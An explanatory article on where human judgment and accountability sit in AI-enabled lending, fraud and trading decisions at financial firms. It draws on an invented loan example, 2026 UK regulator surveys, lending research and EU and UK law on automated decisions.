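# Human Judgment and Accountability for AI Decisions in Financial Firms

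## What is an AI-enabled financial decision, and where do people take part in it?

Banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms use artificial intelligence to score borrowers, flag suspicious payments, price risk and trade. Lenders began using statistical credit scores in the late 1950s. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer.

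An AI-enabled financial decision is one about a customer, a payment or a trade that a statistical or machine-learning system makes, recommends or informs by ranking cases. The system makes the decision if it turns down a loan and no employee reviews the application. It recommends a decision if it shows "decline" to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. It ranks cases if it sorts a thousand alerts so that an analyst starts with the most suspicious. Even when no employee reviews a case, someone at the firm chose the system, and someone will have to respond if the customer complains.

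### One loan application

In an invented example, a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for a loan of £10,000. The bank gathers her application form, a report from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments) and a year of transactions from her current account. Her income varies from month to month, but the form has only one box for monthly income.

A model turns these data into a score. In this example, the score is her estimated probability of default, meaning failure to repay, and it is 14%. The bank built the model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, so the score means that about 14 in 100 past borrowers with similar data defaulted. The bank cannot tell from the score whether she will default.

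The score settles nothing until the bank picks a cut-off, the score at which the answer changes from approve to decline. Say the bank earns £800 on such a loan if the borrower repays and loses £6,000 if she defaults. At a default probability of p, its expected profit is

800 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p

which reaches zero at p = 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. At 14% the bank expects to lose £152, and at 10% it expects to gain £120. A bank that cared only about the profit on each loan would therefore put its cut-off near 12%. One that wanted to grow might go higher, and one that feared a recession might go lower. People choose the cut-off, and with a different one the same model would give the electrician a different answer.

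Many lenders add a middle band for human review. This bank automatically approves applications with scores below 8%, declines those above 16%, and sends the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit applications. The electrician's file arrives with her score and a recommendation to decline. The underwriter could override the recommendation, meaning reverse it in this one case, but follows it. The bank then sends her a notice of the outcome, which in many jurisdictions also includes the main reasons. Hers lists "insufficient income".

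She appeals the decision and attaches three years of tax returns. A second employee finds that she had entered her income from her slowest month. With the correct figure, the score drops to 9%, and the bank approves the loan. The mistake was in the data, and the underwriter's screen did not show it. If she had not appealed, the bank would never have learned of the mistake, because applicants it turns down leave no repayment record.

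### How other decisions differ

A fraud alert flags a payment that may have been made by a thief or because of a scam. A money-laundering alert flags a customer's transactions that may hide the source of criminal money. The table shows the typical case for these and two other kinds of decision.

| Decision | Speed | Volume | Can the firm undo an error? | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
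| Fraud alert | Seconds, before the payment leaves | Every card payment or transfer | It can release a blocked payment; stolen money is hard to get back | A customer whose genuine payment fails, or a fraud victim and the bank |
| Money-laundering alert | Often days or weeks after the transaction | Long queues, many of them false alarms | An analyst can close an alert; a closed account is harder to restore | An innocent customer who loses an account, or the public if crime pays |
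| Insurance claim | Hours to months | Far fewer cases, each with more documents | The insurer can pay later, but the claimant may have gone without repairs | The claimant, or other policyholders if the insurer pays false claims |
| Trade | Fractions of a second to days | Up to very many orders a day | Rarely; the firm must usually trade out at a new price | The firm and its clients, and other investors if prices move |

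In PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs the software company Taktile, says AI could cut the time for small-business lending decisions from weeks to minutes and for insurance claim assessments from months to hours. These are a seller's estimates of what is possible, and he gives no error rates.

Nobody can follow a market at machine speed, but JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That probably refers to the choice of what to buy or sell, because programs have long carried out orders under rules that people set. The article also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that did not communicate could still arrive at manipulated prices by reacting to one another.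 Someone who checked a single trade at a single firm would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

### Four places for human judgment

People can exercise judgment when the firm chooses and approves a system, when someone reviews a single case, when staff monitor results across many cases, and when the firm hears complaints. People at each of these points can see errors that those at the others tend to miss.

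Of the points where people take part, approval has the widest effect. At the electrician's bank, someone chose to use one box for monthly income and set the cut-offs at 8% and 16%, and those choices affect every applicant. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice. It drew them from supervisory work, contact with industry and its testing programmes, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that some firms launched tools before deciding who would govern them. When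 risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, meaning to pass a concern to someone with authority to act on it.

A person who reviews a single case can find facts that the model lacks. The underwriter could have phoned the electrician and asked about her income. But reviewers see only the cases that reach them, and often a system selects those cases. The Paypers reports that one firm in the FCA's examples keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. The FCA considers this good practice, but a customer whose difficulty is not on the list may never reach an adviser.

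Patterns across decisions are visible only in monitoring. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of a group of self-employed borrowers will default, but only 5% do. A reviewer couldn't tell from any single file that the model overestimates their risk, but could see it by comparing predictions with outcomes across the group. Monitoring is also incomplete, because the bank observes repayment only among people it lent to. It can reduce this gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise decline, though this leads to extra defaults.

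Complaints can expose a wrong input that no one inside the bank had reason to doubt, as the electrician's appeal did. But customers have to know that something went wrong before they can complain. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if it fails. Even a well-informed customer will not complain about a harm she cannot see, such as being quoted more for insurance than a similar person. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works well.

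### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" describes how individual decisions are handled. A person is in the loop if she must approve each decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can step in. If nobody has either role, people are out of the loop for that decision.

One bank can use all of these arrangements. An application with a score of 14% goes to an underwriter in the loop, while an applicant at 5% or 25% gets an answer in seconds without any employee reading the file. The bank's fraud system might block payments by itself while a team on the loop monitors the number of blocks and can switch off a faulty rule.

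Staffing explains much of this. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and each review takes 20 minutes, one underwriter can review 24 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing all 1,000 takes 42 underwriters. Reviewing only the 150 in the middle band takes seven. Card payments must clear in seconds, which is too little time for a person to review each one, however many reviewers the bank hires.

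A firm can therefore have people involved at some stages and not at others. The applicant at 25% gets a decision with nobody in the loop, although a committee approved the model, an analyst checks its results each month and a complaints team would take her call. A small lender might instead buy its scores from a supplier and have a clerk sign every decision. The clerk is in the loop, but it may be that nobody there knows how the score works or tracks how the loans turn out. The bank plausibly has more control over its decisions than this lender does, even though the bank's are automatic.

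A person on the loop needs current information and a way to stop the system. Both matter more with AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as querying records or starting a payment. EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). Of these leaders, 65% said they could halt an agent at once, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live. The true shares may be lower because EY advises companies on such controls and relied on respondents' own accounts.

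Agents also make it less clear what a person in the loop should approve. An agent working on a loan file might query the credit bureau, request a document, recalculate income and draft the notice. Approving every step gives up most of the speed, but a person who approves only the notice sees little of what led to it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms raised this problem at meetings in late 2025, and that several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms stand to save money if supervisors expect less case-by-case review, but the difficulty they describe is real.

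One alternative is to set limits beforehand. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum co-chaired by officials of the Bank and the FCA, suggest in the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that firms might build predefined circuit breakers, or automatic stops, into some higher-risk uses. People exercise judgment when they choose the limit, and the stop then works even if no one is watching.

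### What UK firms reported in 2026

The main source on actual practice in the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey the Bank and the FCA have run. Participation was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted when the survey opened. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions on agents. The results describe those firms and not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes.

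| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 86% | All 196 respondents |
| Firm has deployed AI agents | 80% | 105 full responses |
| Agents support human decisions | 80% | 105 full responses |
| Agents act within predefined rules | 46% | 105 full responses |
| Agents need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 105 full responses |
| Agents have broad autonomy | 2% | 105 full responses |
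| Firm relies on deep technical understanding of in-house systems | 77% | Probably the 105 full responses |
| Firm relies on deep technical understanding of third-party systems | 24% | Probably the 105 full responses |

The last two figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), which does not give the number of responses behind them. According to Legal 500, the survey's detailed findings draw on the 105 full responses unless the regulators state otherwise.

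In the 2024 survey, 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, but the respondents and scope changed, so the rise is only a rough guide to the trend. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that the 2024 figure came from 118 firms.

The figures for agents also need careful reading, because firms could report several kinds of agent at once and the 2% with broad autonomy amounts to about two firms. Nor is that 2% the share of financial decisions that no person reviews, since an ordinary credit model, which is not an agent, can decline everyone above a cut-off with no person involved. According to Lewis Silkin (2024), 55% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2024 involved automated decision-making.

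The 80% figure does not mean that agents handle customers' money at most firms. DIGIT reports that tools for office productivity and coding were the most common, and that 16% of respondents used agents for automated messages to customers. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected to have agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that only 13% of Hong Kong financial institutions in a 2026 survey had adopted agents, and another 56% planned to. Differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent may explain much of the gap between 80% and 13%.

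Of the four places where people take part in AI-enabled decisions, UK firms reported more control at approval than in monitoring after launch. Among full respondents, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin found that human approval, review before deployment and supplier checks were widespread. The lower level of monitoring is a concern for machine-learning systems because their accuracy can fall as customers and markets change.

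The weak understanding of bought systems matters because third parties supplied 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The 39% and 53% figures are weighted towards the largest firms, since ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. Stopping a bought system may also be hard, because many firms called their cloud suppliers both critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

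### What banks expect by 2031

Banks worldwide expect to go much further by 2031 than UK firms plan to go within a year. FT Longitude, a research agency in the Financial Times group, worked with SAS and Microsoft to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of the banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS sells risk and AI governance software and Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so both gain if banks decide they need more automation and more controls around it.

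The 76% is consistent with the UK's 9%. The 76% is a five-year expectation about autonomous decisions at banks, while the 9% concerns agents at many kinds of financial firm over the next twelve months. UK firms were also answering their own supervisors, which may have made them more cautious.

The banks' answers about their current controls are more informative than their forecasts, though both are self-reported. Only 18% had fully operational, embedded AI governance, and 19% monitored in real time for drift, a change in a model's behaviour or accuracy over time. Forty-two percent had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits, so a person on the loop at those banks could see a model go wrong and have no agreed way to stop it.

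## Why do financial firms keep people in these decisions?

Most banks in the FT Longitude survey expect AI to make credit decisions by itself by 2031. One lender in China has already tried this, but later brought people back. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the company, which lends to small-business owners, in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Its loan officers decided every application until 2020, and a machine-learning system decided them all from 2021. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses. The system refused so many applicants that growth suffered. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers to make the final decisions.

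This lender wanted to make loans that its model rejected. Firms have other reasons to keep people involved, but several of these are reasons for people to set the cut-off or hear appeals, not to review every case.

### Facts that the data lack

Soft information is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as why her income fell or whether her explanation is believable. The Chinese lender's system uses over 20,000 variables, yet its officers learn new facts in a 30-minute online meeting with each applicant. One officer wrote that a borrower paid suppliers with credit from another company, and that the terms did not appear in the online credit report. Another noted that a food processor's son was willing to help pay the interest.

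Chen and colleagues tested whether such facts increased profits. For loans approved in 2024, they compared the profit on the officers' terms with the estimated profit on the terms the system had recommended. Officers did better relative to the system when their comments were longer or mentioned supply chains, family support, lawsuits or referrals. These effects were small, at roughly 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of the amount lent. Officers beat the system on 52% of all the loans, but a few very bad results made their average profit slightly lower than the system's, by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

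The system had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The main estimate assumes the company would have made those loans anyway, on the system's terms. Another version assumes the money would have earned the average rate on other loans, and it led to the same conclusions. Neither accounts for the possibility that the company would have lent less, which was the problem that led it to bring the officers back.

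Firms may not need a person to weigh soft information. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied a large US bank whose managers could adjust the risk scores of commercial loans based on intuition and experience. Machine-learning programs could replicate the managers' behaviour when given the same soft information along with the financial data. This doesn't show that the managers were right, but it suggests that a person's main contribution may be to collect the soft information, which someone still has to ask the borrower for.

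Soft information therefore supports having a person review unusual files individually and letting applicants appeal with missing information, as the electrician did with her tax returns. It is a weak reason to review a salaried applicant's complete file.

### When conditions change

If a lockdown stops the electrician's work for three months, a model built on data from earlier borrowers may treat the gap as a sign of a failing business, while a banker who has known her for ten years may expect her to recover.

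Italian data from the Covid-19 crisis show something similar for lending to companies. In *How artificial intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi summarise their working paper *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (2025), which compares banks that had invested in AI for credit scoring with banks that had not. In normal times the banks with AI offered better terms, because the banks without it tended to charge long-standing borrowers more and limit their credit. When the crisis came, the banks without AI lent more to these borrowers and cut their rates, while the banks with AI did not significantly change how they treated them.

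The banks with AI responded more strongly to each company's own results. When a company's operating earnings were €0.8 million higher, its loans grew by an extra 1.0% a quarter at banks with AI and 0.4% at the others. This responsiveness is useful in normal times, but plausibly less so when earnings fall at thousands of sound companies at once. The evidence is limited because banks chose whether to invest in AI, and because more lending in a crisis is not always better.

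Staff who monitor results can notice that refusals or defaults are rising and ask for a new cut-off or a new model. At the Chinese lender, the harm from the rate cap showed up in the refusal rate. Changing conditions are therefore mainly a reason to have people monitor results and decide whether to approve a new cut-off or model. Case review may help in the first weeks of a crisis, before repayment data arrive.

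### How many good borrowers to refuse

If the electrician's bank refuses applicants with a default probability of p, it turns away

(1 − p) / p

good borrowers for each default it avoids. At the profit-maximising cut-off of 11.8%, this comes to 7.5 good borrowers. It is 11.5 at a cut-off of 8%, and about 5 at 16%.

The 11.8% counts only the bank's own £800 gain or £6,000 loss. Suppose that a loan she repays is worth £400 to the borrower, and that a default costs her £2,000 in fees and damaged credit. The expected gain to both sides is then

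1,200 × (1 − p) − 8,000 × p

which reaches zero at about 13%. Repayment data can help to estimate these amounts, but can't settle whether the bank should count the borrower's gains and losses along with its own.

People disagree about whether accuracy or equal treatment should come first. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about hypothetical decisions. Some respondents had to choose between accuracy and equal treatment in a system that helps set mortgage rates. Of these, 75% put accuracy first, picking options that moderately or strongly favoured one group, and the rest put equal treatment first. The survey offered no neutral answer, and its example of bias, favouritism towards brunettes, may have seemed less serious than racial bias.

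Firms should make value judgments mainly when they approve a model and set one cut-off for all applicants. If each underwriter decided for herself how many good borrowers to refuse, two applicants with the same risk could get different answers.

### Someone to hear the customer

Bosri and colleagues also asked whether people would accept an employee or an automated system judging default risk when a company sets a mortgage rate. Among those who saw this case, 72.5% found an employee at least somewhat acceptable, and 46.2% found an automated system at least somewhat acceptable. The gap was slightly wider for job applications (75.8% against 44.3%) and almost disappeared for medical insurance premiums (49% against 48%).

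Participants' comments help explain the mortgage result. Some pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may have short credit histories, and that a person could consider how an applicant got into past trouble and whether she has recovered. But participants also worried about employees' prejudices, moods and quotas. They liked automation for its speed and consistency, and thought it suited tasks with clear, fixed rules. The comments suggest, though they don't prove, that the public accepts automation more readily when individual circumstances matter less.

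The survey results can't show that customers want a person to review every application. No respondent stood to lose a home, and respondents chose between an employee and an automated system, with no option for an automated decision that a person would reconsider on request. An appeal could satisfy much of customers' wish to be heard, provided the employee who handles it can change the outcome. That wish therefore supports human judgment at the complaints stage.

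### Someone for regulators and courts to question

A bank needs someone who can answer when a supervisor asks why it refused many self-employed applicants in March. Ruta Merkeviciute is head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets rules for banks in the European Union. In a May 2026 interview reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, she said bankers should always be able to explain to customers and regulators how a bank uses AI and how it reaches its outcomes. She thought more complex models need more human control for this reason.

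An underwriter who saw only a score and a recommendation can explain how she handled one application, but not why the model scored self-employed people as it did. The staff who chose the model, set the cut-off and tracked the results are more likely to be able to explain that, if they kept records. The need for explanation is therefore a stronger reason to have people approve and monitor the model than to have someone sign off on each decision. Requiring a sign-off may leave the underwriter to take the blame for choices she did not control.

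### The case for fewer people

In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in car lending. Automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. These results cast doubt on the approach of lenders like the electrician's bank, which automate easy cases and send difficult ones to people.

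Other experiments are more favourable to human judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) let lenders adjust a machine-generated score. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment in which loan officers did better when encouraged to question the AI.

People are also slow and costly. The Chinese lender approved 28,137 loans in 2024, and a half-hour meeting for each comes to about 14,000 hours, not counting meetings with applicants it refused. The average profit was about 13,000 yuan a loan, so the added profit could cover the cost of the meetings if they improved enough decisions. But the 0.5% shortfall in profit when people were involved doesn't include the officers' pay, so the full shortfall is larger.

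Human judgment also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the borrower. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when they had personal ties to the applicant or to the colleague who brought in the application. They also added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, late on Fridays when weekly targets were due, and in the half hour before dinner. Together, signs of fatigue and complexity explained more of the variation in officers' results than signs of soft information did.

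Human reviewers can also bring prejudice into lending decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who overrides a model's uncertain prediction of low risk and refuses the loan. She may have information that the model lacks or she may be prejudiced, but the applicant is refused either way. If such overrides more often affect a group protected by discrimination law, human review leaves that group worse off than the model alone would. An override can also help an applicant, for example when the model has little data on similar people and the lender approves a loan that the model would have refused.

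Models can also repeat past discrimination, but a firm can run a model on ten thousand old applications and compare its errors across groups, which is much harder to do with an underwriter. The case for less human involvement is therefore strongest for routine, high-volume decisions, but it is serious even for difficult loans.

### Job cuts and human checks in 2026

Several banks planned or considered job cuts in 2026. In May, Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030 as it adopted AI. ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026) puts this at more than 7,000 jobs. HSBC was considering about 20,000 cuts, assuming AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices, and Nordea planned up to 1,500. In October, Barclays said it would cut around 5,000 jobs in 2026 (about 5% of its staff), according to LBC's *Barclays to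 cut 5,000 jobs this year* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Barclays's chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, attributed most of the efficiency gains so far to simpler systems and processes. A Danish finance union saw no correlation between Nordea's cuts and what AI can do. It is also unclear from the announcements how many of the lost jobs involve reviewing decisions, and at Barclays they include software developers.

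In the May interviews, the EBA officials asked for human checks in the same middle and back offices that banks wanted to shrink. Merkeviciute said people should check AI credit assessments at many points in a process, not just at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said technology could already fully automate know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, but that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". The EBA said in its autumn risk report that the benefits of AI depend on sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

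A bank can meet both demands on paper while cutting the time its underwriters have for each file. At the electrician's bank, seven underwriters share 150 files a day, which gives them about 22 minutes for each. With four underwriters, they would have less than 13. A person would still check every file, so the number of human checks would stay the same.

### Does a human check give false assurance?

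Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such checks can do harm. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies to the review of individual cases.

Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do. They worry about its errors and biases, so they require a person to oversee it. But Green argues that most research finds people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. The requirement still makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have rejected. When the system causes harm, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the employee who used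 it.

Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is useless if it doesn't change sentences, and that if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

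Much of this applies outside government, as Green notes, but a lender, unlike a court, loses money on its mistakes. If the electrician's bank approves a bad loan, it loses £6,000 and finds out. It can compare its underwriters' results with the model's and change how they work. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate of approved loans when it evaluated officers. Soft information then added more to profit, and most of the conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and complexity did more. Green's argument is weaker for bad loans because false assurance about them is expensive for the lender.

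A firm's losses do little to expose a bad system or a useless reviewer when the mistake is a refused loan, a frozen account or a denied claim. If the electrician had not appealed, the bank would have unknowingly missed out on an expected profit of £188, based on her corrected default probability of 9%. When a bank freezes an account by mistake, the customer bears most of the harm. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money unless the claimant complains.

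Suppliers are another weak point because a company that sells credit scores does not lose £6,000 when a borrower defaults, and it can point to the lender's underwriters as the safeguard. This matters in the UK because third parties supplied more than half of the AI systems that firms rated highly material.

Green proposes that agencies justify each system in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. A bank can do the first part by requiring evidence that its underwriters improve on the model's score before relying on their judgment. But the public does not get to approve a bank's credit model, and the committee that does works for the bank, which profits from the model.

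## What does the law require a human reviewer to do?

The electrician got her loan because her bank agreed to look at her tax returns. Whether the bank had to look at them depends on where she lives. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, many applicants can insist that a person reconsider a refusal, and the law sets requirements for that reviewer. In the United States, federal law would entitle her to the main reasons for the refusal but would give her no general right to have a person consider her reply.

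The European rules are hard to apply to her case because they focus on decisions made without human involvement, and an underwriter saw her file before the bank refused her. They are easier to apply to the applicant with a default probability of 25%, whom the bank declines in seconds.

### Automated decisions under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so Article 22 clearly covers the applicant at 25%. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.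 According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

Despite the ban, a bank may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant gives explicit consent. The bank must then at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A bank with 1,000 applications a day would probably rely on the contract exception and argue that people can't read them all. A supervisor might reply that 42 underwriters could, so automation is cheaper but not necessary.

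The electrician's case depends on what "solely" means in Article 22. Rijo quotes 2017 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Article 22 probably does not cover the bank's refusal if the underwriter studied the electrician's file and could have approved it, but it probably does if the underwriter clicked "decline" whenever the system recommended it.

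The guidelines also require anyone who reviews an automated decision after it is made to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", as quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was then the UK's privacy regulator. A call-centre employee who can only repeat the refusal does not meet that standard.

### When the score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, which can say that it only supplies a number and that the lender decides. SCHUFA said this to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after a lender turned her down. She had asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase data she thought was wrong. It gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

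The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the bureau would not have to explain the score to applicants because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated it. The bureau therefore needs one of the exceptions to Article 22 for its own scoring and must provide the safeguards that come with it.

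The ruling's reach is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it rests on the referring German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. A bureau whose customers often lend to people with poor scores could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

It probably matters less to the electrician, whose bank calculates its own score, than to customers of the small lender that buys its scores and has a clerk sign every decision. The bought score determines nearly every outcome there, so the supplier may be making automated decisions about people who have never heard of it.

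### What counts as an explanation

The electrician's notice said "insufficient income". In EU law, an applicant who faces an automated decision can demand more than that. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It explained its method only by saying that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

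The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The firm must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

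An explanation of that kind would have helped the electrician. If the bank had written that it used a monthly income of £1,500, and that her score would have been 9% at £2,400, she would have recognised £1,500 as her income in her slowest month. Because the bank wrote only "insufficient income", she had to guess whether it had the wrong figure or wanted borrowers with higher incomes.

A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

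But the duty to explain the logic is firmly established only for automated decisions within Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the electrician can see the data the bank holds about her and have errors corrected. If the underwriter's review was meaningful, though, the decision falls outside Article 22, so she has a weaker claim to an explanation of the score and no right under that article to a second review.

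### A right to a person in consumer credit

The EU's new consumer credit rules largely close this gap. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers the right to human intervention whenever their creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. It therefore covers the electrician even if her underwriter reviewed the file carefully.

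The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her without delay. If it relied on automated processing, it must also tell her so and explain her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

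Article 18 also sets requirements for the assessment that precedes a refusal. The lender must base it on relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and must verify that information, where necessary against documents that can be checked independently. A bank following this rule might have asked the self-employed electrician for tax returns at the start, which would have made the appeal unnecessary.

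A lender may grant the credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so the employee who reviews the appeal cannot approve a loan out of sympathy. The employee could approve this loan only because the tax returns changed the assessment.

Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). If a country is late, an applicant there may be unable to use the directive against a private bank, because directives generally bind private firms only through national law. The directive also protects only consumers, so if the electrician wanted the £10,000 for a work van, she would probably have to rely on the GDPR instead.

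The directive specifies little about who the reviewer should be, but Article 26 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a firm that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, while detecting financial fraud is not.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A screen that shows only "14%, decline" on the electrician's file would make this difficult. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The duties apply to the bank and its supplier,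 and neither article gives the electrician a right to appeal.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. They replace Article 22's general ban, which had exceptions, with permission subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

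A UK bank can therefore automatically refuse the applicant at 25% without relying on one of the old exceptions. Article 22C requires the bank to give her information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Repeating the lender's general privacy notice is not enough. The lender must act on a challenge within one month, or within three if the request is complex and the lender explains the delay.

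The person who handles the challenge should see all the relevant data and original facts, consider any new evidence and have the authority to alter the decision. Firms should also track what happens to these challenges. If reviewers regularly change the outcome, the system may have a fault.

The electrician has these rights only if she was refused without "meaningful human involvement", the phrase UK law now uses to define a solely automated decision. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.

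A person has to do this for every decision. Under the guidance, occasional spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either, so the bank's refusals would not qualify as human decisions just because a committee set the cut-offs.

Her underwriter's review might count as meaningful. The bank's underwriters have 20 minutes for each file and can override the recommendation. The bank would still need to show that her underwriter looked beyond the score, for example at the account transactions, and understood how the model treats irregular income. Failing to notice the wrong income figure would not by itself make the review meaningless.

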